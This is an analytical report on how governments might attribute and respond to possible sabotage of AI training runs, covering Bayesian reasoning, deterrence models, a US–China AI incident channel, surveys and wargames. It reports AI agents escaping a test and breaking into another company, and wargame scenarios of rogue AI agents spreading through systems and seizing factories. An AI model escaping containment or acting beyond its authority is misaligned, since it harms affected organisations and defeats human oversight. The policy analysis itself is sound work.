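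A saboteur who privately admits an act to the victim gives up a good deal of deniability. According to a large body of research cited in *Cover Stories* (Joseph and Malis, 2026), governments preserve plausible deniability by avoiding direct evidence of their secret policies. A private admission is direct evidence that the victim can leak. This risk makes the admission somewhat more credible, because a government that wasn't serious would be less willing to take it.

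The victim also has to consider whether the admission is true. If a large training run fails by accident, a rival could claim to have caused it and gain a reputation for being able to stop AI projects. A real saboteur could prove its claim with details only the culprit would know, such as which file it altered and when. But those details would help the victim find and close the way in, which may prevent the saboteur from attacking again, so Green and Long's problem arises again after the attack.

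A simpler weakness of denials is that guilty governments risk little by lying when the victim has no proof. In the earlier invented example, the victim of a stalled run thought there was a 58% chance of sabotage. If guilty governments deny sabotage 95% of the time, a denial from its rival should lower that estimate only to 57%. If half of guilty governments confessed, a denial would lower it to 41%.

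A denial would be more credible if the government making it had something to lose by being caught in a lie. Two governments that regularly exchange warnings, and expect to need each other's warnings later, are in that position. A government could also support its denial with evidence, such as records of where its agents had been operating. It might be reluctant to do so, because the victim could learn from the same records which other networks those agents had entered.

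### The US–China channel for AI incidents

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel that might help with some of this. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the channel to Chinese officials in Manhattan on September 20, in a proposal that left out export controls on chips, according to Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). Five days later, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the White House announced the agreement in a fact sheet, according to the Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

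*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes very short, almost identical statements from the two governments. The White House promised a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese version says "AI incidents". Neither passage defines an incident. The governments also established a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due in November.

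In a speech on November 10, Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) adds that the alerts would cover incidents involving each country's own models, and that Bessent gave no start date and didn't explain how anyone would handle an alert. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), public statements a week later still didn't specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning.

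In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, several outside experts discussed what might prompt the two countries to use the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent gaining unauthorized access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital. His Brookings colleague Melanie Sisson divided incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks with AI.

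The channel, as Bessent describes it, is best suited to accidents that the responsible government wants to disclose. If American agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese company, as OpenAI's agents did with Hugging Face, Washington could tell Beijing that nobody had ordered it. That would be very useful in the first few hours, when Beijing might otherwise assume the break-in was deliberate. But Washington would have to know about the incident first. Triolo said both governments would first need rules requiring their own companies to report serious incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling the other side. OpenAI took several days to realize that its models had attacked Hugging Face, so even strict reporting rules wouldn't always produce a prompt warning.

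Beijing would also have to believe the message, since a government could say "our agents got loose" truthfully after an accident or as an excuse after a deliberate attack. A warning is more convincing if it arrives before the victim has noticed anything, because a guilty government would usually prefer to wait and see whether anyone found out. Technical details that help the victim stop the attack would make it even more convincing. Triolo thought that the channel could remain useful when tensions were high, but that its survival would depend on how the two sides protected sensitive information.

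The channel is less suited to a stalled training run. The developer may have no sign that a foreign model was involved, and the government that caused the stall has no reason to send an alert. The victim could use the channel to ask, but would presumably receive a denial. Even so, having technical staff ask over an established line might be less dangerous than having a president ask in public, since an innocent rival could answer without having to respond to a televised accusation.

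Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made by AI. The next day Trump told reporters that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, a change from his earlier argument that regulation would hold back American companies. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not say what the guardrails would be, when the two governments would negotiate them or how they would apply.

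## How should a government respond when it cannot tell who acted, or whether anyone did?

When a training run stalls and nobody knows why, a government should usually help repair the damage and keep investigating rather than retaliate. An unexplained stall is weak evidence of sabotage, and even weaker evidence against any one suspect. But a government that already expects sabotage can follow the same reasoning and end up attacking an innocent rival.

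### What a stall proves

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a sabotaged run stalls without explanation 60% of the time. The rest of the time, the sabotage fails or looks like a fault the engineers think they understand. A run that nobody has sabotaged stalls without explanation 20% of the time. In quiet times, the government thinks any given run has a 2% chance of being sabotaged.

Out of 1,000 such runs, saboteurs have tampered with 20, and 12 of those stall. Of the other 980, 196 stall. Only 12 of the 208 stalls come from sabotage, so a stall raises the estimated chance of sabotage from 2% to about 6%.

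If a crisis over something else has already raised the government's estimate of the chance of sabotage to 20%, then out of 1,000 runs, 120 stall because of sabotage and 160 stall by accident, so the same stall means a 43% chance of sabotage. The engineers have the same logs and error messages as before. A stall is still three times as likely with sabotage as without it, and the difference between 6% and 43% comes entirely from what the government believed beforehand.

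| Estimated chance of sabotage before the stall | After the stall |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6% |
| 20% | 43% |
| 50% | 75% |
| 60% | 82% |

These are estimates of the chance that anyone sabotaged the run. If the government has two equally likely suspects, a 43% chance of sabotage means about a 21% chance that each suspect did it. If it thinks one suspect is twice as likely as the other, the chances are 29% and 14%.

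### How sure is sure enough?

Suppose a government gains B by punishing a guilty rival, for instance by discouraging the next attack, and loses C by punishing an innocent one, which might start a war nobody wanted. If p is the probability that the suspect is guilty, retaliation is worthwhile on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × C, or equivalently when p exceeds C/(B + C). This threshold is 75% if C is three times B, and 50% if the two are equal.

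No government can measure B and C precisely, but the formula identifies what its ministers have to judge. They may disagree about retaliation because they interpret the evidence differently, or because one of them worries more about hitting the wrong country.

Suppose a government retaliates only if it is at least 75% sure of sabotage, and it put the chance at 20% before a run stalled. The stall alone won't lead it to retaliate. Twelve out of every 28 stalls, or about 43%, are sabotage, and the government punishes none of them. A rival who knows this can keep sabotaging runs as long as he leaves no further evidence.

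A government with only one suspect retaliates after every stall if it starts by estimating a 60% chance of sabotage. Even if that estimate is right, 18% of its retaliations are for accidents. The share rises to 94% if the true chance is 2%. The formula can't correct a bad starting estimate, which a frightened government is likely to have.

Theory could also raise a government's estimate of the chance of sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting against the other whatever the other does. Cooperation would give the highest economic growth, but the model predicts that each will sabotage the other. A government that took this literally would be nearly certain of sabotage before anything had gone wrong. But the prediction depends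 on the payoffs Root assumes, and he finds that cooperation may become possible once the model includes shared dangers such as AI that escapes human control.

*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) describes the Stuxnet worm, which made centrifuges at Iran's Natanz nuclear facility malfunction for more than a year. The Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or sabotage by their own people. They didn't retaliate because they didn't know that a foreign state had attacked them. European security researchers eventually found the worm, which had spread to computers all over the world. Natanz is probably the closest precedent for the sabotage of an AI training run.

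The Americans knew about the Titan Rain intrusions of the early 2000s. According to Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks*, hackers took helicopter specifications, flight-planning software and plans for a NASA Mars orbiter from military networks. The trail led to internet addresses in China, but Washington didn't retaliate because it couldn't be sure who was behind the attack.

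The opposite mistake nearly happened in 1998. According to Baliga and colleagues, the Pentagon discovered intrusions into its networks while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq. The intrusions came through Abu Dhabi, and investigators at first blamed Iraq, which the crisis had made the obvious suspect. The United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi before learning that the hackers were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel, whose hacking had nothing to do with the crisis.

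### Hiding behind a more obvious suspect

Baliga and colleagues built a mathematical model of how rivals behave when they know the victim has this problem. The model has one defender and several potential attackers. At most one attacker gets a chance to strike, and he knows how much he would gain by striking. The defender then receives a signal, which is all the evidence it has about what happened.

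The defender's signal can mislead in three ways. In a false alarm, the defender sees signs of an attack when nobody attacked. In a detection failure, it misses a real attack. In a misidentification, the evidence points to the wrong rival. The defender combines the signal with what it knows about how often each rival attacks, and retaliates against any rival whose probability of guilt is above a threshold, which is 75% in the model's first worked example.

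An attacker strikes if the gain is worth more to him than the added risk of punishment. If the defender would punish him 30% of the time when he had done nothing and 70% of the time when he had attacked, attacking adds only 40 percentage points of risk. A government that retaliates for accidents therefore gives its rivals less reason to hold back, since it may punish them even if they do nothing.

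The main result is that an aggressive rival draws suspicion away from the others. Suppose a piece of malicious code points equally to two countries, and the first has been attacking three times as often as the second. The defender will think there is a 25% chance that the second is guilty. If the first country then triples its attacks, that chance falls to 10%. The second country can now attack with less fear of punishment, so it attacks more, which takes some suspicion off the first.

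This feedback doesn't make attacks increase without limit. The defender's suspicion of each rival depends on how often that rival attacks compared with the others, so if they all double their attacks, the defender suspects each of them at least as much as before. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model always has a single equilibrium.

Real attackers seem to hide behind other likely suspects. American authorities say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a plausible culprit because of its earlier hacking. The model predicts that attackers will prefer to imitate a country that attacks often, is easy to detect and identify, and uses methods that are easy to copy. So when a government is good at recognizing one rival's attacks, that rival becomes a better disguise for others.

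A government worried about sabotage of its AI developers would therefore be wrong to watch only its main rival. If the United States blames China for every stalled training run, for example, any other country with capable hackers can sabotage American runs with little risk of being blamed.

### Better evidence can weaken deterrence

In the model, a government that gets better at investigating attacks often suffers fewer of them, but not always.

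Baliga and colleagues use an invented case to show how it can go wrong, in which Israel or Saudi Arabia might attack Iran. At first, Iran misses a third of Israeli attacks and correctly identifies the rest. It misses a third of Saudi attacks, mistakes a third for Israeli ones and correctly identifies the rest. Israel attacks in 80% of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia in 50%. When the evidence points to Israel, Iran can be 76% sure, just above the 75% it requires. When the evidence points to Saudi Arabia, Iran can be certain.

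Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. Evidence pointing to Saudi Arabia used to be conclusive, but now it makes Saudi guilt only 38% likely, so Iran stops acting on it. Saudi Arabia starts attacking at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, so Iran's confidence that Israel is responsible for them drops to 62%, and it stops retaliating against Israel as well. In the end both countries attack whenever they can, and Iran never retaliates.

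The example uses numbers chosen to produce this result, since Iran began only one percentage point above its threshold. It shows that better detection can backfire, but not that it often does.

Refining good evidence can backfire too. In a second invented case, the United States retaliates against North Korea on evidence that might be a false alarm. It then discovers a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use, but can find it in only a quarter of their attacks. The Americans always retaliate when they find the snippet, but they retaliate less when it is missing, because they have more reason to doubt that North Korea did it. North Korea's attack rate rises from 25% to 33%.

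The model's results on evidence are below, with examples of what they might mean for an AI developer:

| Change in the evidence | Effect on deterrence in the model | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting more attacks and identifying their authors correctly | Strengthens it | Logs that tie a theft of weights to a known hacking group |
| Fewer false alarms | Strengthens it | Faster diagnosis of faulty chips |
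| Detecting more attacks of every kind, with no change in how well investigators tell suspects apart | Strengthens it | Monitoring more of the training cluster |
| No longer detecting attacks that it can't attribute confidently enough to punish | Strengthens it or leaves it unchanged | Ceasing to search for poisoned web pages that anyone could have written |
| Detecting more attacks that are especially hard to attribute | Can weaken it | Starting to search for such pages |
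| Refining evidence that was already enough for retaliation | Can weaken it | Learning to spot a rival's favorite tool, so that its absence seems to clear him |

The web-page examples show the limits of the model, which considers only whether the evidence helps to deter attackers. A developer who finds a poisoned page can also delete it, and the benefit would usually outweigh a small loss of deterrence.

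Reducing false alarms may be the most useful item in the table. In the invented crisis, 20% of unsabotaged runs stalled without explanation, so an unexplained stall meant a 43% chance of sabotage. If better diagnosis cut that rate to 5%, the chance would rise to 75%, and at 2% it would be 88%. Ordinary engineering could therefore do a lot to deter saboteurs, though it wouldn't show which of several suspects was guilty.

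A government can also decide in advance how it will respond. In the model, a defender that can commit to a policy suffers fewer attacks from everyone. It should generally promise more retaliation than it would choose after an attack, when it is too late to deter that attack. But the best policy may involve less retaliation when the evidence is very ambiguous. *A Potent-but-Patient Approach to Cyber-Deterrence* (2019), by the same three scholars, recommends aggressive retaliation when the origin of an attack is clear and forbearance when it isn't. It also recommends directing extra threats at the rivals who are easiest to deter, who may not be the most aggressive.

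The model is less convincing on how severely a government should retaliate. It implies that adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's options always strengthens deterrence. But the model ends when the defender retaliates, so it leaves out the other side's response. Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that it also omits some objections to threatening nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack, such as the danger of making nuclear first use seem normal.

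### When someone else wants the fight

Schelling mentioned mischief by a third party in 1960 but didn't analyze it. Baliga and Sjöström's *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict* models a provocateur who wants his own country's leader to take a hard line against a foreign leader.

Each leader chooses a hawkish or a dovish policy. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a hawkish leader loses 3 points if the other is also hawkish and 2 if the other is dovish. A dovish leader loses 5 points if the other is hawkish and nothing if the other is also dovish. Both leaders would then prefer peace, but each should choose the hawkish policy if he thinks the other is more than 50% likely to choose it.

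The provocateur knows how his own leader is inclined. If the leader is already set on war or peace, a provocation is useless because it only makes the other country more hostile. If the leader is wavering, the provocateur does something inflammatory in public. The foreign leader concludes that his opponent is about to take a hard line and takes one himself. The first leader expects this and does the same, leaving both worse off than they would have been without the provocateur. His presence makes even days without a provocation more dangerous, because the foreign leader infers from the quiet that his opponent probably isn't wavering, and most wavering leaders would have chosen peace if left alone.

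Baliga and Sjöström give the example of the December 2001 attack on the Indian parliament by militants who, they say, were sponsored by Pakistan's intelligence agency. India mobilized for war, and Pakistan's president moved troops from the Afghan border, where they had been pressuring militants, to the Indian border.

This kind of manipulation works only where each leader becomes more aggressive when he expects the other to be aggressive. If each would back down instead, the provocateur couldn't gain anything. The provocateur in the model also acts in public, and everyone knows who he is and what he wants. A country that secretly sabotaged an American training run so that Washington would blame Beijing would be using a different method, because it would need the Americans to be wrong about who did it.

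In the stalled-run example, how hard that would be depends on how likely the government thought Beijing's guilt was beforehand. If it started at 2%, the stall raises its estimate to 6%. To reach the 75% bar, it would need further evidence that was 49 times as likely if Beijing was guilty as if it was innocent. If it started at 20%, the evidence would need to be only 4 times as likely, and a few Chinese-language comments in the code might be enough. If it started at 60%, with China as its only suspect, the third party wouldn't have to plant anything, because the stall alone would raise the estimate above 75%.

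Baliga and Sjöström also find that tension helps a provocateur who doesn't know how his own leader is inclined. When tension is low, his provocation may make the foreign leader more hawkish while his own stays dovish, the outcome he least wants. So a government should be most suspicious of convenient evidence during a crisis, when such evidence is also most likely to persuade it.

The two leaders can't easily agree to ignore provocations. Each wants the other to calm down even if he plans to take a hard line himself, so a leader's appeal for calm is weak evidence of his own intentions. A leader who does nothing may also look weak at home, which is a reason to investigate quietly at first.

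### Three assumptions that may not hold

Deterrence depends on the attacker fearing punishment. An AI system that breaks into a company without orders, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, may have no such fear. Suppose investigators are 90% sure that a rival country's AI system attacked a laboratory, but think there is a 40% chance that, if it did, nobody ordered it to. The probability that the rival's government ordered the attack is then only 54%.

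In the model, such a system is like an attacker who strikes at every opportunity, so it makes everyone else less suspect. But the victim could still punish carelessness by demanding compensation, based on the 90% chance that the system came from the rival country. A mistaken demand does far less harm than a mistaken strike, so the victim could act on weaker evidence. Governments that expected to pay for escaped agents would have a reason to make their companies keep agents contained.

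In the model, the defender also decides only once, with all the evidence it will ever have. A real government can wait for more evidence. The Iranians would have known far more about their centrifuges if they had been able to question the researchers who later found Stuxnet. But waiting can make retaliation less valuable, because by then it can no longer stop the attack and the public may have lost interest. If B falls by half while C stays the same, the bar rises from 75% to 86%. A government that takes a year to become 80% sure may therefore fall short of the bar, even though 80% would have been enough at the time of the attack.

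Delay can sometimes help. If a saboteur is still at work, investigators may catch him in the act. Meanwhile, the developer can restart the training run from an earlier saved copy of the model. Such repairs help whether a foreign agent or a faulty cable caused the problem, so the government can pay for them before it knows who, if anyone, was responsible.

The third assumption is that the government hears about the attack. Sukin and Hedgecock (2026), in *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, point out that publicly justifying an accusation can draw attention to flaws the victim hasn't fixed. An AI developer might also hide a theft from its own government, for fear of losing contracts or investors.

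If developers do this often, thieves will come to expect it and have less reason to fear retaliation. The government will also start from too low an estimate of how common theft and sabotage are. A rival who gets away with an attack can't tell whether the government held back or never knew, so the government gets no credit for its restraint.

### What people say they would do

Survey experiments can show whether people's instincts resemble these calculations. Researchers describe an invented attack, randomly vary some details for each respondent, and compare the answers.

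Hedgecock and Sukin (2023), in *Responding to Uncertainty*, asked members of the public about cyberattacks and physical attacks. They varied the damage, how certain the government was of the attacker, and how long it took to find out. Support for retaliation was high whatever the scale of the damage. Uncertain attribution and slow discovery reduced support for both kinds of attack, and had a larger effect than anything else they varied. A late and doubtful finding about a stalled run would probably reduce support for retaliation for both reasons.

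The effect of doubt on public support for retaliation also depends on the suspect. *Cyberattacks and public opinion* (2024) reports an experiment in which 2,025 Americans chose between pairs of scenarios. For example, intelligence might be 70% certain that China was responsible in one scenario and 40% certain that the United Kingdom was in the other (Georgia Tech, *Grappling With Uncertainty Amid Cyberattacks*, 2024). Support for retaliation fell as certainty fell, but the size of the drop depended on the suspected country and the respondent's political party.

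A government can reasonably demand more certainty before punishing an ally, because a mistake would do more harm. But a 70% estimate should already include whatever makes China a likely culprit. Someone who reads it and then adds his own distrust of China counts the same suspicion twice.

Respondents weren't always eager to retaliate, even for real attacks. Sukin and Hedgecock reported in The National Interest's *American Public Reticent to Retaliate Against SolarWinds Hack* that the American public was "highly skeptical" of retaliating for the hack, despite calls from both parties to do so.

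Sukin and Hedgecock's 2026 experiment used 735 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets read that an attacker had crossed the Somali border and struck American forces in a coastal city, with four American and eight Somali casualties. The attacker was the Iranian army, insurgents sponsored by Iran, or insurgents with no stated sponsor, and the attack was either armed or a cyberattack. Each cadet picked a response, ranging from doing nothing, to sanctions and hacking, to an armed attack on a state.

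The researchers counted a response as escalation if it went from covert to overt, for instance by answering a cyberattack with an armed attack or by striking Iran for something its proxies had done. About 41% of cadets escalated after a cyberattack and 5% after an armed attack. But their preferred responses to deniable attacks were milder. When the Iranian army carried out the attack, 27% wanted an armed attack on Iran, compared with 7% when Iranian-sponsored insurgents did, although 71% of the cadets given the insurgent scenario thought the insurgents had strong ties to Iran.

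Part of the first result comes from how escalation was counted. A cadet who reads about an armed attack by a national army can't escalate, because he has no more overt option to choose. Sukin and Hedgecock checked for this by comparing the cadets' answers with random choices. After a cyberattack by Iranian-sponsored insurgents, 54% of cadets escalated, compared with 43% expected from random choice. After an armed attack by the same insurgents, 9% escalated, compared with 29% expected from random choice. The pattern is therefore real, though smaller than the raw percentages suggest.

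Most versions of the story also told the cadets who the attacker was, so the experiment is better evidence of how future officers might treat an act that a government could disown than of how they might treat one by an unknown attacker. *Denying the Obvious* similarly finds that people are less inclined to escalate when the attacker denies an obvious act, although an earlier experiment by Pischedda and Cheon found no significant effect.

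One group of 245 cadets did have to guess, because they read about insurgents with no stated sponsor. Of these, 104 thought that no state supported the insurgents, and 141 thought that one did. Among those 141, the most common guess was Iran, with 44, followed by China with 29 and Russia with 20. The story gave no evidence against any of these countries, but the survey had asked the cadets for their opinion of Iran beforehand, which may have put it in their minds.

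## What happened in exercises where the attacker was unknown?

The West Point cadets each chose a response alone, whereas players in a crisis game have to debate and agree on advice to a president. When nobody could say who had attacked, players usually wanted better evidence before they chose a response, and they looked for measures that would help no matter who was responsible. But some were ready to act against a rival on evidence they knew was inconclusive.

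### A warning from an unidentified source

Hermann, Hermann and Cantor (1974), in *Counterattack or Delay*, reanalyzed a series of simulation runs that posed a problem much like Schelling's. A nation received a warning of an imminent strategic attack from an unidentified source, and its decision makers could counterattack or delay. Seven variables seemed to distinguish the nations that counterattacked from those that delayed.

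Some of these described the nation's economic strength, its military forces and whether it had a system that would let its weapons survive an attack. Others described how tense the decision makers thought the world was and how ambiguous they found the situation. The last two were the decision makers' style of deciding and their self-esteem.

Schelling had hoped that weapons able to survive a surprise attack would keep deterrence stable. Such weapons did matter in the simulations, but Hermann and colleagues concluded that stability in an extreme crisis also depended on other factors. Leaders can still be nervous when their missiles are in hardened silos.

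Although the simulated warnings came from an unidentified source, how ambiguous the decision makers thought the situation was still helped to predict what they did. The same may be true of a stalled training run. Two ministers who read the same engineers' report might disagree about how much it leaves uncertain.

The seven variables are better treated as leads than as established causes, because searching through many variables will probably turn up a few that seem important only by chance. The simulations also concerned an imminent strategic attack, which puts decision makers under much more time pressure than a training run that has already stopped.

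### Twenty-six deaths in Los Angeles

In the mid-1990s, RAND ran exercises called "The Day After in Cyberspace". In its "Day After" method, players face a worsening crisis and are sometimes then asked what someone should have done beforehand. RAND now uses the method for AI. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials.

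*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of players facing an unknown attacker. RAND ran the exercise four times over two months, starting in spring 2025, with different players each time. Each run took two hours and needed no preparation. The players acted as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the American president in a crisis, and a facilitator played the national security adviser. Experts briefed the players, who then discussed courses of action that their imaginary staffs had drawn up.

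Fifty people took part, of whom 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. The mix varied widely between runs. The third had one official and eleven analysts, and the last had eleven officials and no analysts.

In the first of two turns, the players learned of a huge cyberattack on the United States. It had hit self-driving vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries reported similar attacks. The government was struggling to work out who was responsible, and the players weren't told.

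All four groups discussed who the attacker might be, because the answer determined what they wanted to do:

| Suspected author | Response the players favored | Part they wanted China to play |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move first to prevent Chinese action elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait | None, as the enemy |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Member of the coalition |
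| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads | Close partner |

The players saw these responses as mutually exclusive. The United States could hardly mobilize against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for deep cooperation against a rogue AI. It also couldn't safely wait for certainty, since a rogue agent would keep spreading.

An example with invented numbers shows why the players valued attribution so highly. Suppose the government thinks there is a 50% chance that China carried out the attack, a 20% chance that terrorists did and a 30% chance that a rogue AI did. Preparing for war with China gains 10 points if China is guilty, but loses 10 if terrorists are and 20 if a rogue AI is. Asking China for help loses 10 points if China is guilty, but gains 5 if terrorists are and 10 if a rogue AI is.

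On average, preparing for war then loses 3 points and asking for help loses 1, so the government should do neither. If it could find out who was responsible before choosing, it would gain 9 points on average, minus whatever it lost by waiting. If the other two suspects remain equally likely, asking China for help gains points on average when the chance that China is responsible is below 44%, and preparing for war does so when that chance is above 62%. Between those figures, doing neither is best.

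The players looked for "no-regret" responses, their term for steps worth taking whoever the attacker was. These included strengthening the cyberdefenses of critical infrastructure and of military command and communications, isolating data centers that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralize dangerous robots, drones and vehicles.

Such steps can still do harm. The players expected their emergency measures to have serious side effects on the economy and society, but didn't know how serious. They also doubted that the government could carry out a wide shutdown of connected machines, and wanted a way to turn off only the riskiest ones. Beijing might also mistake a sudden effort to protect American military communications for preparation for war, though Smith and colleagues don't list this among the issues the players raised.

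Uncertainty about the attacker made the players look for safe options. But players in all four runs also worried about further attacks, and they said that not knowing whether more were coming would push them toward more aggressive responses and toward preventive measures, even disruptive ones. A government whose training run had stalled might react the same way if it feared for its other training runs.

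In the second turn, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading through computer systems worldwide. The agents had begun to take over factories, and nobody knew their goals. A group that had spent the previous week preparing for war with China would now have needed its help.

All four groups said that cooperation with other countries, including China, would be vital. They wanted a private channel to Beijing, set up by the two governments before the crisis. They also wanted to attack the agents, and suggested measures ranging from isolating an infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which destroy electronics. Even after the players identified the agents as the attackers, they didn't know how to influence them, because the agents didn't communicate and had no known demands. The players asked for a better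 understanding of a rogue agent's motives, and for ways to tell whether an attack by an AI agent was an accident.

Attribution came up in all four runs, which is good evidence that experienced people will see it as the central problem in such a crisis. *Cyber ShockWave Report*, on an earlier American simulation, had already called attribution "a particular difficulty" in responding to cyberattacks. The runs are weaker evidence of what a government would do, because Smith and colleagues report the themes that came up but not what each group finally recommended. It is therefore unclear whether any group would have moved against China in the first turn.

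The design probably influenced the themes too. RAND's notetakers listened for capabilities and plans that the government would need, which helps explain why they found many. RAND also made small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs. The series is called "Day After AGI", which gives participants a reason to suspect an AI before the briefing starts.

The scenario was also easier than a stalled training run in one way. With 26 people dead and machines malfunctioning across the country, the players knew that something serious had happened to more than one company's computers. They could argue about who was behind it without first showing that it was more than an ordinary breakdown.

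### When players already have a suspect

RAND's "Cyber Surprise" scenario gave the players a much more obvious suspect. *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article on RAND's report, describes six sessions in 2025. The players were RAND analysts, outside experts and, in some cases, former senior officials, and they again acted as a Principals Committee.

In one exercise, American intelligence learns that China has built an AI system called LING MAO, which can find and repair weaknesses in software. As China starts using it, the United States begins to lose its long-standing secret access to Chinese networks. Over the next week, cyberattacks hit American manufacturing, banking and telecommunications, and Taiwan suffers crippling disruptions just before a typhoon. The evidence points to Beijing but isn't conclusive. China's government might have ordered the attacks, its AI might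 have escaped control, or a third party might be exploiting the confusion.

Many players argued for aggressive countermeasures anyway. They suggested sabotaging the Chinese system, or using America's remaining secret access before it disappeared. Some raised the possibility of an intelligence operation to get hold of the model. Several described the situation as "use it or lose it".

The players didn't know who was behind the cyberattacks, but they knew who had built LING MAO and that it was closing off American access. Several of their arguments were about that loss of access and the lasting shift in power it might bring. Those arguments would have applied even without the cyberattacks. The sessions therefore show that players will consider a preventive strike against a rival's AI, but they are much weaker evidence that players will punish a rival for an act it may not have committed.

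Senior players who believed a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage proposed sabotage and theft, the same deniable acts that the United States might fear from China. They complained that they had little reliable information about how capable the Chinese system was or how far comparable American models had progressed. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* pools observations from 26 games held between June 2025 and February 2026. Cyber Surprise was one of the five scenarios.

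CSIS, the publisher of *Red Kraken*, also published a 2025 study of three games about deadly cyberattacks, with funding from the Smith Richardson Foundation. Harding, Dickson and Pusztaszeri, in *A Playbook for Winning the Cyber War*, put senior people from government, industry and research organizations into a mock Principals Committee. Each game had a different suspect, and the quality of the evidence varied:

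| Suspect | Attack on the United States | Deaths | Evidence about the author | Times players said "kinetic" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Electrical grid, in winter | A few, indirectly | Security companies disagreed, and American intelligence had no assessment yet | 2 |
| China | Water plant in Chicago | Some, with thousands poisoned | Low confidence in Chinese guilt | 6 |
| Iran | Hoover Dam | Thousands | High confidence in Iranian guilt | 20 |

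"Kinetic" is military jargon for physical force, such as bombing. The discussions followed the same pattern as the word counts, which are a crude measure. In the Iran game, players immediately called for military strikes. In the other two, doubt about who the attacker was slowed players down. One player said they needed both to stall for time and to take forceful action.

The Russia game had the weakest evidence, and the players disagreed about how long to wait. One security company blamed the Russian government with high confidence, while another blamed politically motivated hackers. Some players were willing to accuse Russia publicly before they were sure. Others wanted definite attribution first, and one asked how they could justify to allies the use of force. But those who wanted to wait also worried that a long delay would fail to deter Moscow from doing more.

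The evidence against China was only slightly better, yet the players had fewer doubts about who was responsible. Beijing had just ordered a quarantine of Taiwan, and the United States was mobilizing to help the island. The crisis gave China an obvious motive and took most of the players' attention. The word "Taiwan" appears 50 times in the transcript and "Chicago" 11 times. A government whose best AI model stopped training during such a crisis would probably be just as quick to settle on a suspect.

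Players in all three games also had to consider how a response would look at home. One player dismissed cyber and covert retaliation because nobody would know about it, and wanted something people could see: "A physical visual—that's how the American people are." Others disagreed that the public needed sharp retaliation abroad to feel reassured.

The player who wanted visible retaliation was thinking of American voters. A covert response might still have reached the Russian or Chinese government, but it wouldn't have shown the public that their government was responding. The preference for visible retaliation is a serious problem when attribution is uncertain, because a government that has targeted the wrong country can quietly stop a secret operation but can't take back an air strike. Covert retaliation was also less available than some players had assumed. In the Russia game, the player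 in charge of cyber operations said new options would take weeks to prepare.

The three games can't show how much of this was due to attribution, because the number of deaths rose from game to game along with certainty about the attacker, and Iran is militarily weaker than Russia or China. Harding and colleagues acknowledge this and say they want to run more games that isolate each factor. They expected players to choose a strong military response only after a high death toll.

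Most players also said that the attacker's intent didn't matter. In the China game, one argued that anyone who put lye into drinking water must have known that people would die. In Robot Insurgency, by contrast, players wanted to know whether an AI agent had attacked on purpose. The difference makes sense, because a government can be held responsible for the predictable results of its orders, but an AI agent may have attacked without orders from anyone.

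### When there may have been no attack

In April 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American research organization, ran a simulation that it describes in *Responding to the Unknown* (2025). Players represented American bodies such as the CIA and the State Department, as well as foreign actors such as China. They first received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at a leading AI laboratory. Later they saw signs of foreign interference and weaknesses in infrastructure, and heard that China might have discovered AGI.

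Of these exercises, this one most resembles a stalled run, because the players had to consider an accident before they could ask who was to blame. They debated how to verify the intelligence, how to contain the problem and what response would be proportionate. One attendee said that no plan or manual existed for any of it. The exercise shows that a game can begin with an incident of unknown cause, but the institute's account doesn't include the players' decisions, so we learn little about where that leads. The order of the clues could also have influenced the players, because each new piece of information made an innocent explanation less likely.

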